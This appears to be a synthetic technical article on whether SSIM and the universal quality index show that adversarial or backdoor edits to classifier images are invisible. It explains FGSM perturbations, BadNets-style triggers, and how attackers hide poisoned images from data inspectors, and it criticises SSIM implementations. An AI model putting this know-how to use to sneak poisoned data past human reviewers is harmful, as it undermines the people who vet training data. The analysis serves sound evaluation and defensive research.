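# SSIM and the universal image quality index as measures of how visible an adversarial or poisoned image edit is

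## Image edits that attack a classifier, and what it means for one to be visible

The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images are. It grew out of the universal image quality index (UQI), which Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik published in 2002; SSIM followed in 2004. Both indices compare an edited image with its original in small windows, and both equal 1 when the two images are identical. Engineers developed them to grade the damage that compression, blur and noise do to pictures. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers now also use them as evidence that people will not notice an attacker's edits. Judging whether a high score is good evidence for that requires some terms from computer security and the study of human vision.

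### Adversarial examples, poisoned images and triggers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labelled pictures. An attacker can tamper with the pictures the trained model receives or with the ones it learns from.

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone edits after training so that the model misreads it. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph and so changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives the two answers: "panda" before the edit, "gibbon" after it. The pattern moved each pixel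 by about one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary 8-bit image can hold. Its formula is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the size, and $\epsilon$ then sets one size for all pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small step can be enough. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the edit shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. That shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change at any single pixel stays at $\epsilon$.

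*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training samples, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it. In a simple case, the attacker adds pictures of dogs labelled "cat", and the model learns the wrong label. A *backdoor attack* is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen answer in response to a *trigger*, which is a pattern or transformation. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a yellow square onto training pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting model classified ordinary signs about as well as a model trained on clean data. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

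A trigger can be a patch, but Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also list patterns spread thinly over the whole picture, everyday objects such as glasses, and geometric warps. A poisoned image is "dirty-label" if the attacker gives it a false label and "clean-label" if it keeps a plausible one.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the *attack success rate* of a backdoor as

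$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

This is the share of test images from other classes that the model $f_\theta$ assigns to the target class after the function $T$ applies the trigger. For adversarial examples, the success rate is the percentage of edited images that the model misclassifies or, if the attacker wants a particular answer, the percentage that get that answer. Neither rate accounts for whether a person would notice the edit. An attacker could reach 100% by swapping every picture for a different one, so papers also measure how small the edit is. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of adversarial attacks, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that success and invisibility conflict, because stronger edits usually succeed more often and are easier to see.

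### Who must not notice

An attacker who poisons images has to get them past whoever checks the training data. Turner and colleagues describe the small black-and-white corner pattern of early backdoor attacks as clearly visible on natural images, and they designed a fainter one. They were at least as concerned about labels, since a picture of a frog labeled "bird" looks wrong however well the attacker hides the trigger. A similarity score between two images cannot detect a false label. Turner and colleagues also note that stealth may matter only during training, because an attacker whom nobody is watching can apply the trigger at full strength once the model is in use.

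It is less clear that an adversarial example has to fool a person. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if people could not tell the edited input from the original, and found no compelling case. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that subtlety helps attackers by giving them deniability and may delay discovery. NIST recounts a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the real attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimised perturbations. Invisibility therefore matters more clearly for poisoning,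 where a person may well look through the data, than for many attacks on a finished model.

### Three questions inside the word "imperceptible"

Attack papers differ on what counts as "imperceptible" and on whether an attack has to be imperceptible at all. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) contrasts researchers who require a change that nobody can perceive with others who accept plainly visible noise as long as it stays inside a small patch.

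- **Visibility:** can a person tell the edited image from its original? Gilmer and colleagues prefer the term "indistinguishable" here, because it keeps the comparison with a starting point in view.
- **Naturalness:** does the edited image look odd on its own? Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, observe that attacks on physical objects typically aim to be unsuspicious even if people can see them, and that no universal notion of "unsuspicious" exists.
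- **Quality:** how bad does the image look? The answer is a grade, and two images that are both visibly damaged can earn very different ones.

The answers can easily differ for the same edit. Anyone who compares a photograph with a slightly brightened copy side by side will see the change, yet the copy looks natural and some people will like it better. A single bright green pixel in a grey sky hardly lowers the quality of a picture, but a viewer who spots it will know that something is wrong.

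A viewer can recognise a dog in an edited image and still see the strange pattern on top of it, so naming the image's class correctly doesn't show that the viewer missed the edit. Papers sometimes draw that conclusion anyway. *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) concludes that people do not easily notice its edits because volunteers nearly always named the true class of the edited images. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) warns that edits are often visible despite the usual claim that they are imperceptible, because artifacts appear once an attack has to work reliably against hardened networks.

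Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to supply a judge. *SoK* (2024) defines indistinguishability using a "human-like distinguisher", a judge whose abilities match those of a person or of any real system, but acknowledges that human image perception has no well-established mathematical framework. When a paper reports SSIM and no human test, SSIM serves as the judge.

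SSIM and UQI are *full-reference metrics*, which means that computing them takes both the edited image and its original. A real inspector usually lacks the original. Someone checking pictures collected from the web has only the picture, and perhaps its label. A slight warp or colour shift that is obvious side by side may therefore pass inspection, so a low score does not prove that an inspector would object. It is safer to infer from a high score that an inspector would not object. If people cannot tell an edited image from an ordinary original even when they see both, an inspector who sees only the edited one has nothing to notice in the pixels. However, it remains an open question whether a high score establishes that people cannot tell the two apart.

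In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) inferred stealth from image measurements, as is usual. They computed SSIM between each poisoned image and its clean version. They also used BRISQUE, a quality score that needs no original, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares whole collections of images. The differences were small in most cases, which they read as "demonstrating the good stealthiness of most attacks". They noted exceptions, including an attack whose trigger is often highly visible. They did not use viewers to get from small differences to stealth.

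### Pixel norms, PSNR and LPIPS

SSIM competes with several other measures of how large an edit is. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the edited image $x'$ and the original $x$, and let $N$ be the number of pixel values. The three pixel norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

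Different norms of an edit $\delta$ measure the number of changed pixels, the overall size of the change and the largest change at any pixel. A *perturbation budget* is a limit $\epsilon$ on one of these norms, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, which the researcher sets before the attack. Budgets on the largest change often appear as fractions of the brightness range, such as 4/255.

*Mean squared error* (MSE) averages the squared differences, and the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

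$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for an 8-bit image. Higher PSNR means a smaller error, and identical images have infinite PSNR. If an edit raises or lowers every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image by one level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025)$, or 48.1 dB. A different edit to the same original image brightens one square of 10 by 10 pixels by ten levels and leaves the rest unchanged.

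| Edit | Pixels changed ($L_0$) | $L_2$ norm | Largest change ($L_\infty$) | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level at every pixel | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| Ten levels in a 10 × 10 square | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 48.1 dB |

PSNR is the same for both, although the square would probably stand out against a clear sky and the one-level noise would not. PSNR depends only on the total squared error, so for images of a given size and range it carries the same information as the $L_2$ norm. A budget of $\epsilon$ on the largest change also guarantees a minimum PSNR. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the MSE cannot exceed $\epsilon^2$, so a budget of 4/255 keeps PSNR at or above 36.1 dB whatever the edit looks like.

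Attack researchers know these limits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used all three norms while stating that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any pixel norm. They also reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik in which images at equal $L_2$ distance from a reference look very different from one another. Such failures are the reason for using an index like SSIM.

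A more recent alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), measures the distance inside a trained neural network. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) sets out the steps. Feed both images to the network and record the activations at several layers. Normalise them across channels at each position, multiply each channel by a fixed weight, and take the distance between the two images at that position. Then average over positions and add up the layers:

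$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{p}\big\|\,c_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{p} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{p})\,\big\|_2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_p$ and $\hat y'^{\,l}_p$ are the normalised activations of the two images at position $p$ of layer $l$, $c_l$ holds the channel weights, and $H_l W_l$ is the number of positions. Common implementations square the distance at each position. Lower values mean more similar images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a version without learned weights as the perturbation budget, in place of a pixel norm, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked in 2014 that distance in a network's feature space must be a flawed guide to perception if the network can assign entirely different classes to images that look the same to people.

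### How researchers test people

The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change that an observer detects under stated viewing conditions. Near that limit, an observer detects the same change on some trials and misses it on others, so experimenters choose a share of trials, often half or three quarters, that counts as detection. The limit depends heavily on conditions such as how long the observer has to decide and whether they have a motive to look for differences, both of which Gilmer and colleagues mention.

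*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, tested whether people could see a change to an image by asking them if two images were the same or different. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second gap between them. The task had 160 test pairs and, as controls, 32 identical pairs and eight with heavy noise. Without the identical pairs, a participant who always answered "different" would appear to detect every change. Three people judged each pair, so the result can take only four values, from unanimous "same" to unanimous "different", as *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) explains. This is a coarse measure, since if each viewer had a 30% chance of noticing an edit, all three would miss it about a third of the time.

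In a *forced-choice test*, the observer must pick one of the given answers. In the common version, as *LipSim* (2023) describes it, the observer sees a reference and two variations and picks the variation more similar to the reference. This ranks the variations but reveals little about visibility, because both may be indistinguishable from the reference or both may be obviously different. In a version better suited to detection, the observer sees the original beside the edited image and picks the edited one. Guessing is correct 50% of the time, so a group whose accuracy stays close to 50% over many trials probably cannot see the edit.

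A *mean opinion score* measures an image's quality as the average rating from a group of viewers, commonly on a five-step scale from "bad" to "excellent". Some published forced-choice results are derived from these scores. For example, *JLD* (2026) takes two distorted versions of a picture, checks that their mean opinion scores differ by a statistically significant amount, and counts the higher-rated one as the human choice.

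*Rank correlation* expresses how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$ and $n$ is the number of images. If a metric and a panel of viewers order five images identically except for one swap of neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.9. Even a value of 1 would not reveal at what score people stop noticing a distortion, and a test set full of heavy distortions can produce a high value without a single image near that point.

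### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

The claim to test is that a high SSIM or UQI shows that an edit is invisible. This is true only if viewers fail to detect edits that score above some cut-off, and the same cut-off works for noise, patches, warps and colour shifts in both plain and busy pictures.

Some of the evidence needs no viewers, since anyone can calculate an edit's score and look for conspicuous edits that score close to 1. Rating experiments on blur, compression and similar damage show how well the indices match human opinion on the distortions they were designed to measure. Experiments in which people judge adversarial images or inspect poisoned ones are closer to the situation that attack papers describe. The score tables in those papers show which values researchers treat as high, and whether openly visible triggers reach the same values. The most demanding test is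 a deliberate search for failures, in which an optimiser changes the image as much as it can while keeping the index high, and people then report whether they can see the result.

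## How the universal quality index and SSIM are computed

### The case against mean squared error

Mean squared error depends only on the differences between matching pixels, so shuffling both images in the same way doesn't change it. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, added noise to a photograph, then applied the same rearrangement to both pictures, sorting the pixels by brightness. The MSE stayed at 404, but the noisy copy looked far noisier after the rearrangement, and its SSIM fell from 0.859 to 0.148.

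MSE also doesn't depend on the signs of the differences. Adding 20 levels to every pixel gives an MSE of 400, and so does adding or subtracting 20 at random, though the first picture is just brighter and the second looks grainy. In Wang and Bovik's example of such a pair, SSIM was 0.982 for the constant shift and 0.403 for the random one.

The established remedy was to model human vision. In *Why Is Image Quality Assessment So Difficult?*, Wang, Bovik and Lu describe how such a model splits both images into bands of coarse and fine detail, weights the errors in each band by people's sensitivity to it, discounts errors that nearby texture hides, and adds up the rest. They doubted that this worked. Experimenters had mostly measured sensitivity near the threshold of visibility, but most image processing causes distortion well above it. Models that worked on sine waves also did much worse on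 natural photographs. In a large industry test, eight or nine competing methods, including plain PSNR, performed statistically alike.

They started instead from the hypothesis that vision mainly extracts structure from a scene. If so, a measure of lost structure should approximate the damage that people perceive. UQI was their first such measure, and the abstract of *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002) states that "no human visual system model is explicitly employed".

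This history matters for attack papers because SSIM's designers deliberately gave up visibility as their target. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, the paper that introduced SSIM, argue that people can see some distortions clearly without objecting to them. They distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. The copy with stretched contrast scored 0.917 and the blurred one 0.705. They note that viewers easily see the change in the stretched copy, but they consider its high score correct because a simple brightness correction would almost restore the original. This is a sensible way to grade compressed film, but it means a high score was never meant to rule out a visible change. Their objection to threshold measurements is also weaker here, because an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed works close to the threshold of visibility.

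### The universal quality index

Take a small window at the same place in both images. Let $x$ be the original pixels in it and $y$ the edited ones, with means $\mu_x, \mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2, \sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. The mean measures brightness and the variance measures contrast. The covariance is large if the two windows get lighter and darker at the same pixels. Wang, Lu and Bovik, in *Video Quality Assessment Using Structural Distortion Measurement*, give the index as

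$$Q = \frac{4\,\sigma_{xy}\,\mu_x\,\mu_y}{(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2)}$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ splits it into three factors:

$$Q = \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}}_{\text{correlation}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}}_{\text{luminance}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}_{\text{contrast}}$$

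Correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The luminance and contrast factors range from 0 to 1. The luminance factor is 1 when the two windows have equal means, and the contrast factor is 1 when they have equal variances. An edit that raises the mean from 100 to 120 lowers the luminance factor to 0.984, and one that doubles the standard deviation lowers the contrast factor to 0.8. Neither edit affects the correlation if it only rescales the pixel values. Because the factors are multiplied, a single factor near zero brings the whole score near zero.

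The window is 8 by 8 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so a 512 by 512 image has 255,025 window positions. The $Q$ values at these positions form a map of the image, and the reported score is their unweighted average.

Two images with nearly the same mean squared error (MSE) can have very different quality scores. Wang, Lu and Bovik compressed two test photographs, "Tiffany" and "Mandrill", to MSEs of 165 and 163, respectively. The Tiffany portrait, which has large smooth areas, scored 0.37, and the close-up of the mandrill's fur scored 0.80.

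### Flat and dark windows, and the constants that repair them

If a window is uniform in both images, both variances are zero and $Q$ becomes 0/0. The same happens if the window is black in both, because both means are zero. A program can catch these exact cases with a special rule, but nearly uniform or nearly black windows are harder to handle. In a patch of clear sky, for example, the variances are tiny, so $Q$ depends almost entirely on the faint grain in the two images. If the original is exactly flat and the edit adds any variation, however faint, the covariance is zero and so is $Q$.

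Wang and colleagues blamed these nearly flat regions for UQI's disappointing match with human ratings in their 2004 test. SSIM adds a small constant to the top and bottom of each comparison:

$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_y\mu_x}{C_1 + \mu_y^2 + \mu_x^2}, \qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_y\sigma_x}{C_2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x^2}, \qquad s = \frac{C_3 + \sigma_{xy}}{C_3 + \sigma_y\sigma_x}$$

They set $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$, $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$ and $C_3 = C_2/2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. For 8-bit images $L$ is 255, so $C_1$ is about 6.50 and $C_2$ about 58.52. With this choice of $C_3$ the top of $c$ is exactly twice the bottom of $s$, and the product $l \cdot c \cdot s$ simplifies to

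$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

If $C_1 = C_2 = 0$, then $l$ is UQI's luminance factor and the fraction is the product of UQI's correlation and contrast factors, so SSIM becomes UQI. With positive constants, two identical flat windows score 1, and a faint edit to a flat window lowers the score slightly instead of reducing it to 0.

SSIM also replaces UQI's square window, which left blocky artefacts in the quality map. The 2004 paper uses an 11 by 11 window whose weights fall off from the centre along a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The final score is still the unweighted average of the local scores at all window positions.

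SSIM still exaggerates small differences in dark windows. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, compared a black image with one at level 2 of 255, a difference that is hard to see. Their SSIM is $C_1/(4+C_1)$, or 0.62. The same two-level difference between 253 and 255 gives 0.99997.

The 2004 paper justifies the luminance comparison by Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in brightness is roughly proportional to the background brightness. It relates the contrast comparison to masking, in which busy texture tends to hide changes. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that both effects involve what a viewer sees against a background within one image, while SSIM compares windows from two images. The objection is fair in theory, but for a small edit the original picture is in effect the background to the change, so the comparison has some basis.

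### A worked example with faint noise

Suppose that an edit raises half the pixels in a window by two levels and lowers the other half by two, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The mean stays the same, so the luminance factor is 1. The noise has variance 4. In a flat window the original has variance 0, the edited version has variance 4 and the covariance is 0:

$$\mathrm{UQI} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{0 + 58.52}{0 + 4 + 58.52} = 0.936$$

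In a textured window with a variance of 900, the edited version has variance 904 and the covariance stays at 900:

$$\mathrm{UQI} = \frac{1800}{1804} = 0.998, \qquad \mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{1800+58.52}{1804+58.52} = 0.998$$

The MSE is 4 and the PSNR is 42.1 dB in both windows.

UQI is 0 in the flat window for noise of any strength, whether one level or fifty, so an invisible edit and a glaring one get the same score there. SSIM falls as the noise gets stronger. It is also lower in the flat window than in the textured one, which is the right direction because people find noise harder to see in texture.

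A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If $\delta = y - x$ is the edit, with mean $\mu_\delta$ and variance $\sigma_\delta^2$ within the window, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{\mu_\delta^2}{C_1 + \mu_y^2 + \mu_x^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{C_2 + \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x^2}\right)$$

The two numerators add up to the mean squared error (MSE) of the window. SSIM therefore uses the same error as MSE, but divides the part due to a brightness shift by the squared brightness and the rest by the local contrast. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller review earlier work by Dosselmann and Yang, who compared SSIM with an MSE computed over the same windows. The two were closely related over a range of images, with a coefficient of determination between 0.93 and 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller conclude that this undermines the case for calling SSIM a perceptual index. It seems safer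 to conclude only that the perceptual part of SSIM is in its two denominators.

### Multi-scale SSIM, complex-wavelet SSIM and DSSIM

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images, because the detail that a viewer can see depends on resolution and distance. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, blur and halve both images four times, which gives five scales. They compute $c$ and $s$ at every scale and $l$ only at the coarsest:

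$$\text{MS-SSIM} = l_5^{\,0.1333}\prod_{j=1}^{5}(c_j s_j)^{\gamma_j}, \qquad \gamma = (0.0448,\ 0.2856,\ 0.3001,\ 0.2363,\ 0.1333)$$

Eight observers set the exponents of MS-SSIM by choosing which images, distorted at different scales, looked equally good. The exponent for full resolution is so small that if pixel-level noise halves $c_1 s_1$ without affecting the coarser scales, MS-SSIM falls by only 3%. It can therefore stay high for the fine noise found in many adversarial examples. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also found that $s$ can be negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value, so some programs return an error code. MS-SSIM is easily confused with MSSIM, which is ordinary SSIM averaged over an image.

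Complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) deals with small shifts and rotations, which lower ordinary SSIM sharply although the picture looks much the same. It replaces pixels with wavelet coefficients $c_{x,i}$ and $c_{y,i}$, complex numbers that record the strength of local detail and, as a phase, its position:

$$\text{CW-SSIM} = \frac{2\,\big|\sum_i c_{x,i}\,c_{y,i}^*\big| + K}{\sum_i |c_{x,i}|^2 + \sum_i |c_{y,i}|^2 + K}$$

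$K$ is a small stabilising constant and the star marks the complex conjugate. A small shift of the picture changes all the phases in a neighbourhood by about the same amount, so the absolute value of the sum barely changes. When Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait of Einstein slightly to the right, SSIM fell to 0.404, but CW-SSIM fell only to 0.933.

DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) usually means $(1-\mathrm{SSIM})/2$. It turns SSIM into a distance that is 0 for identical images, so an SSIM of 0.98 becomes a DSSIM of 0.01. *DSSIM* (2022) introduces a different index with the same name, for the floating-point output of scientific simulations.

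### Choices that change the score

Many programs compute SSIM, but they differ in at least six respects. An attack paper that reports only the SSIM value doesn't specify any of them.

The most obvious differences between implementations are in the window's width and weighting. According to *Image Thresholding* (2026), the default width in scikit-image, a widely used Python library, is 7 pixels. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 for the same library, so naming the software may not be enough to identify the width used. It also lists an unweighted 8 by 8 window, moved four pixels at a time, for the video tool FFmpeg. *Bayesian multi-exposure image fusion for robust high dynamic range ptychography* (2024) uses a 9 by 9 window with Gaussian weights. Width matters a great deal for small images. In a 32 by 32 image, an 11-pixel window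 has 484 positions, and 121 of them (25%) include a single altered pixel at the centre. A 7-pixel window has 676 positions, of which 49 (7%) include that pixel.

Programs also differ in how they handle the image border. The 2004 code averages only over windows that fit entirely inside the image. *DSSIM* notes that this can reduce the emphasis on pixels near the edges. Other programs extend the image with zeros or with its mirror image. Backdoor triggers often sit in a corner, so this choice can directly affect how they are scored. With an 11-pixel window on a 32 by 32 image, a 3 by 3 patch right in the corner touches 9 of the 484 window positions. If a program pads the image and centres a window on every pixel, the patch touches 64 of 1,024, more than three times the share.

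The 2004 paper specifies SSIM for greyscale images and leaves its use on colour largely undefined. The usual procedure is to convert both images to grey first. Raising blue by 50 levels and lowering red by 19 visibly changes the colour but shifts the grey value by only about 0.02 of a level, so SSIM stays at practically 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller advise against using SSIM on colour images at all.

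Other programs score a brightness channel and two colour channels separately and take a weighted average. FFmpeg weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Wang, Lu and Bovik used 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 for video. If an edit leaves brightness unchanged and halves the score of each colour channel, the overall score is 1.0 in greyscale, 0.9 with FFmpeg's weights and 0.85 with Wang, Lu and Bovik's. Averaging over red, green and blue gives another score.

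The data range $L$ is the easiest setting to get wrong, because both constants depend on its square. Neural-network software commonly stores pixels as fractions between 0 and 1, in which case $L$ should be 1. The ptychography paper sets $L$ to the difference between the largest and smallest values in the two images. The table shows the results of five settings on the flat window with noise of ±2 levels.

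| Pixel values and setting of $L$ | SSIM of the flat window |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255, $L = 255$ (correct) | 0.936 |
| 0 to 1, $L = 2$ (software assumes −1 to 1) | 0.983 |
| 0 to 255, $L = 100$ (images span only 100 levels) | 0.692 |
| 0 to 255, $L = 1$ | 0.0002 |
| 0 to 1, $L = 255$ | 1.000 |

With the last setting, a black image compared with a white one scores 0.87. Wang and colleagues called their factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that the performance of the index was fairly insensitive to them. That finding concerns agreement with human ratings, which can stay the same when all the scores shift together, but such a shift makes a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 stricter or looser.

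Image size matters because the designers meant SSIM for images of a certain scale. Zhou Wang's page, *The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, recommends computing $F = \max(1, \mathrm{round}(N/256))$, where $N$ is the height or width in pixels, then averaging blocks of $F$ by $F$ pixels and shrinking the image by a factor of $F$ before scoring it. This averaging weakens fine noise. For a 512-pixel image, $F$ is 2, so the variance of independent ±2 noise drops from 4 to 1 and the flat-window score rises from 0.936 to 0.983. Below 384 pixels, $F$ is 1 and the step changes nothing. Many classifiers take 224-pixel inputs, which are below this limit, but the photographs people make them from are often above it.

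Rounding matters less, except for very faint edits. An attack program computes its edit in fractions of a level, while an ordinary image file stores whole levels. Noise of ±0.4 on a flat window gives an SSIM of 0.997 before saving and exactly 1 afterwards, because rounding removes the edit and perhaps the attack's effect. A score describes what a viewer would see only if the researcher computed it from the saved file. Programs also differ on whether they round grey values to whole numbers after converting from colour.

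### How far implementations disagree

*Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons* (Lomont, 2023) compared several programs with the original MATLAB code on altered versions of the Einstein portrait. Part of the comparison is below. "Linked version" is an independent program that the original SSIM site links to.

| Edit | Original code | SSIM-PIL | OpenCV example | Same code in Octave | Linked version |
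|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Contrast change | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
| Impulse noise | 0.840 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.803 |
| Blur | 0.694 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.892 |
| JPEG compression | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.832 |

Most of the differences are between 0.01 and 0.03, but the linked version's score for blur is 0.2 higher. Even in Octave, a free program meant to run MATLAB code unchanged, three of the five scores differ. Scikit-image matched the original only after Lomont adjusted many of its parameters.

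Lomont then ran the programs on 982 images from LIVE, a standard collection of damaged photographs for which the SSIM team had published its own scores. The largest errors were about 0.3 and the average was between 0.07 and 0.08. The main cause was the shrinking step, which none of the existing programs performed correctly. Zhang's *Evaluation of SSIM* also gives this omission as a reason researchers have reported different SSIM results on the same data. LIVE photographs are around 768 by 512 pixels, so the Einstein figures are probably a better guide to the size of the errors on small classifier inputs.

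Other comparisons also found that SSIM scores depend on the implementation. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (2024) scored synthetic MRI scans with three Python libraries. Scikit-image and TensorFlow both returned 0.0001, while TorchMetrics returned 0.10. Those images hardly resemble their references, so the gap is weak evidence about scores near 1. Venkataramanan and colleagues, including Bovik himself, tested about a dozen versions and called SSIM a "bendable ruler". On one large collection, SSIM's rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 depending on the version.

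Attack papers often rank methods by SSIM differences of 0.01 or 0.02. A difference that small at least reflects the edits when one paper computes every score with the same program, but it may come entirely from the software when the scores are from different papers.

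## How the indices respond to each kind of edit, by calculation

A single conspicuous edit that scores near 1 disproves the claim that a high score always means an invisible edit. An invisible edit with a low score shows that the index exaggerates some changes. Calculation cannot show where viewers stop noticing edits, because the formulas don't include measurements of what people see. A white square on a grey card is obviously visible, but finding out whether people see noise of two levels in a photograph requires an experiment.

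Attackers use patches, faint noise, brightness changes, warps and colour shifts. A few lines of arithmetic give the index values for a simple version of each, assuming 8-bit pixels and SSIM's standard constants.

### A small patch

In the earlier example of a 32 by 32 image, a 3 by 3 corner patch touches only 9 of the 484 positions of an unpadded 11 by 11 window. Even if all nine windows scored zero, the mean SSIM would be 475/484, or 0.981. The same patch in the centre touches 13 × 13 = 169 windows, and the mean could drop to 0.651 if they all scored zero.

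The actual loss is smaller, because the Gaussian weights favour the middle of each window and a patch in the corner of the image always lies near a window's edge. Suppose the image is a uniform grey of 128 and the patch is pure white. The one window that contains the whole patch gives it 0.2% of the total weight and scores 0.65. The other eight windows score between 0.90 and 1.

| Edit to a uniform grey image | Windows affected | SSIM | PSNR |
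|---|---|---|---|
| White 3 × 3 square in the corner | 9 of 484 | 0.999 | 26.6 dB |
| White 3 × 3 square in the centre | 169 of 484 | 0.82 | 26.6 dB |
| Noise of ±1 level at every pixel | 484 of 484 | 0.983 | 48.1 dB |

The white square in the corner gets a better score than noise of a single level, although the square is clearly visible and the noise is probably invisible on most screens. Moving the square to the middle lowers its score by 0.18, though a viewer would see it in either place.

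Larger images dilute a patch further. A patch of $p$ by $p$ pixels well inside an image of $n$ by $n$ pixels touches $(p+10)^2$ of the $(n-10)^2$ windows. In a 224-pixel image, a 37 by 37 patch touches 2,209 of 45,796, or 4.8%. The mean SSIM therefore stays at 0.95 even if every one of those windows scores zero. (It could go slightly lower, since a window in which light and dark change places can score below zero.)

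Averaging the local scores causes this problem, but it is optional. Wang and Bovik present it as a simple way to combine the scores and mention weighted versions. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested several alternatives against human ratings. One was to average the fourth power of each window's loss, which makes a few bad windows count for much more than many slightly imperfect ones. If nine of 484 windows score zero and the rest are perfect, the loss is 0.019, while the same total loss spread evenly over the image gives about 0.0000001. On TID2013, a collection of 3,000 damaged pictures, this method raised SSIM's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.66 to 0.75.

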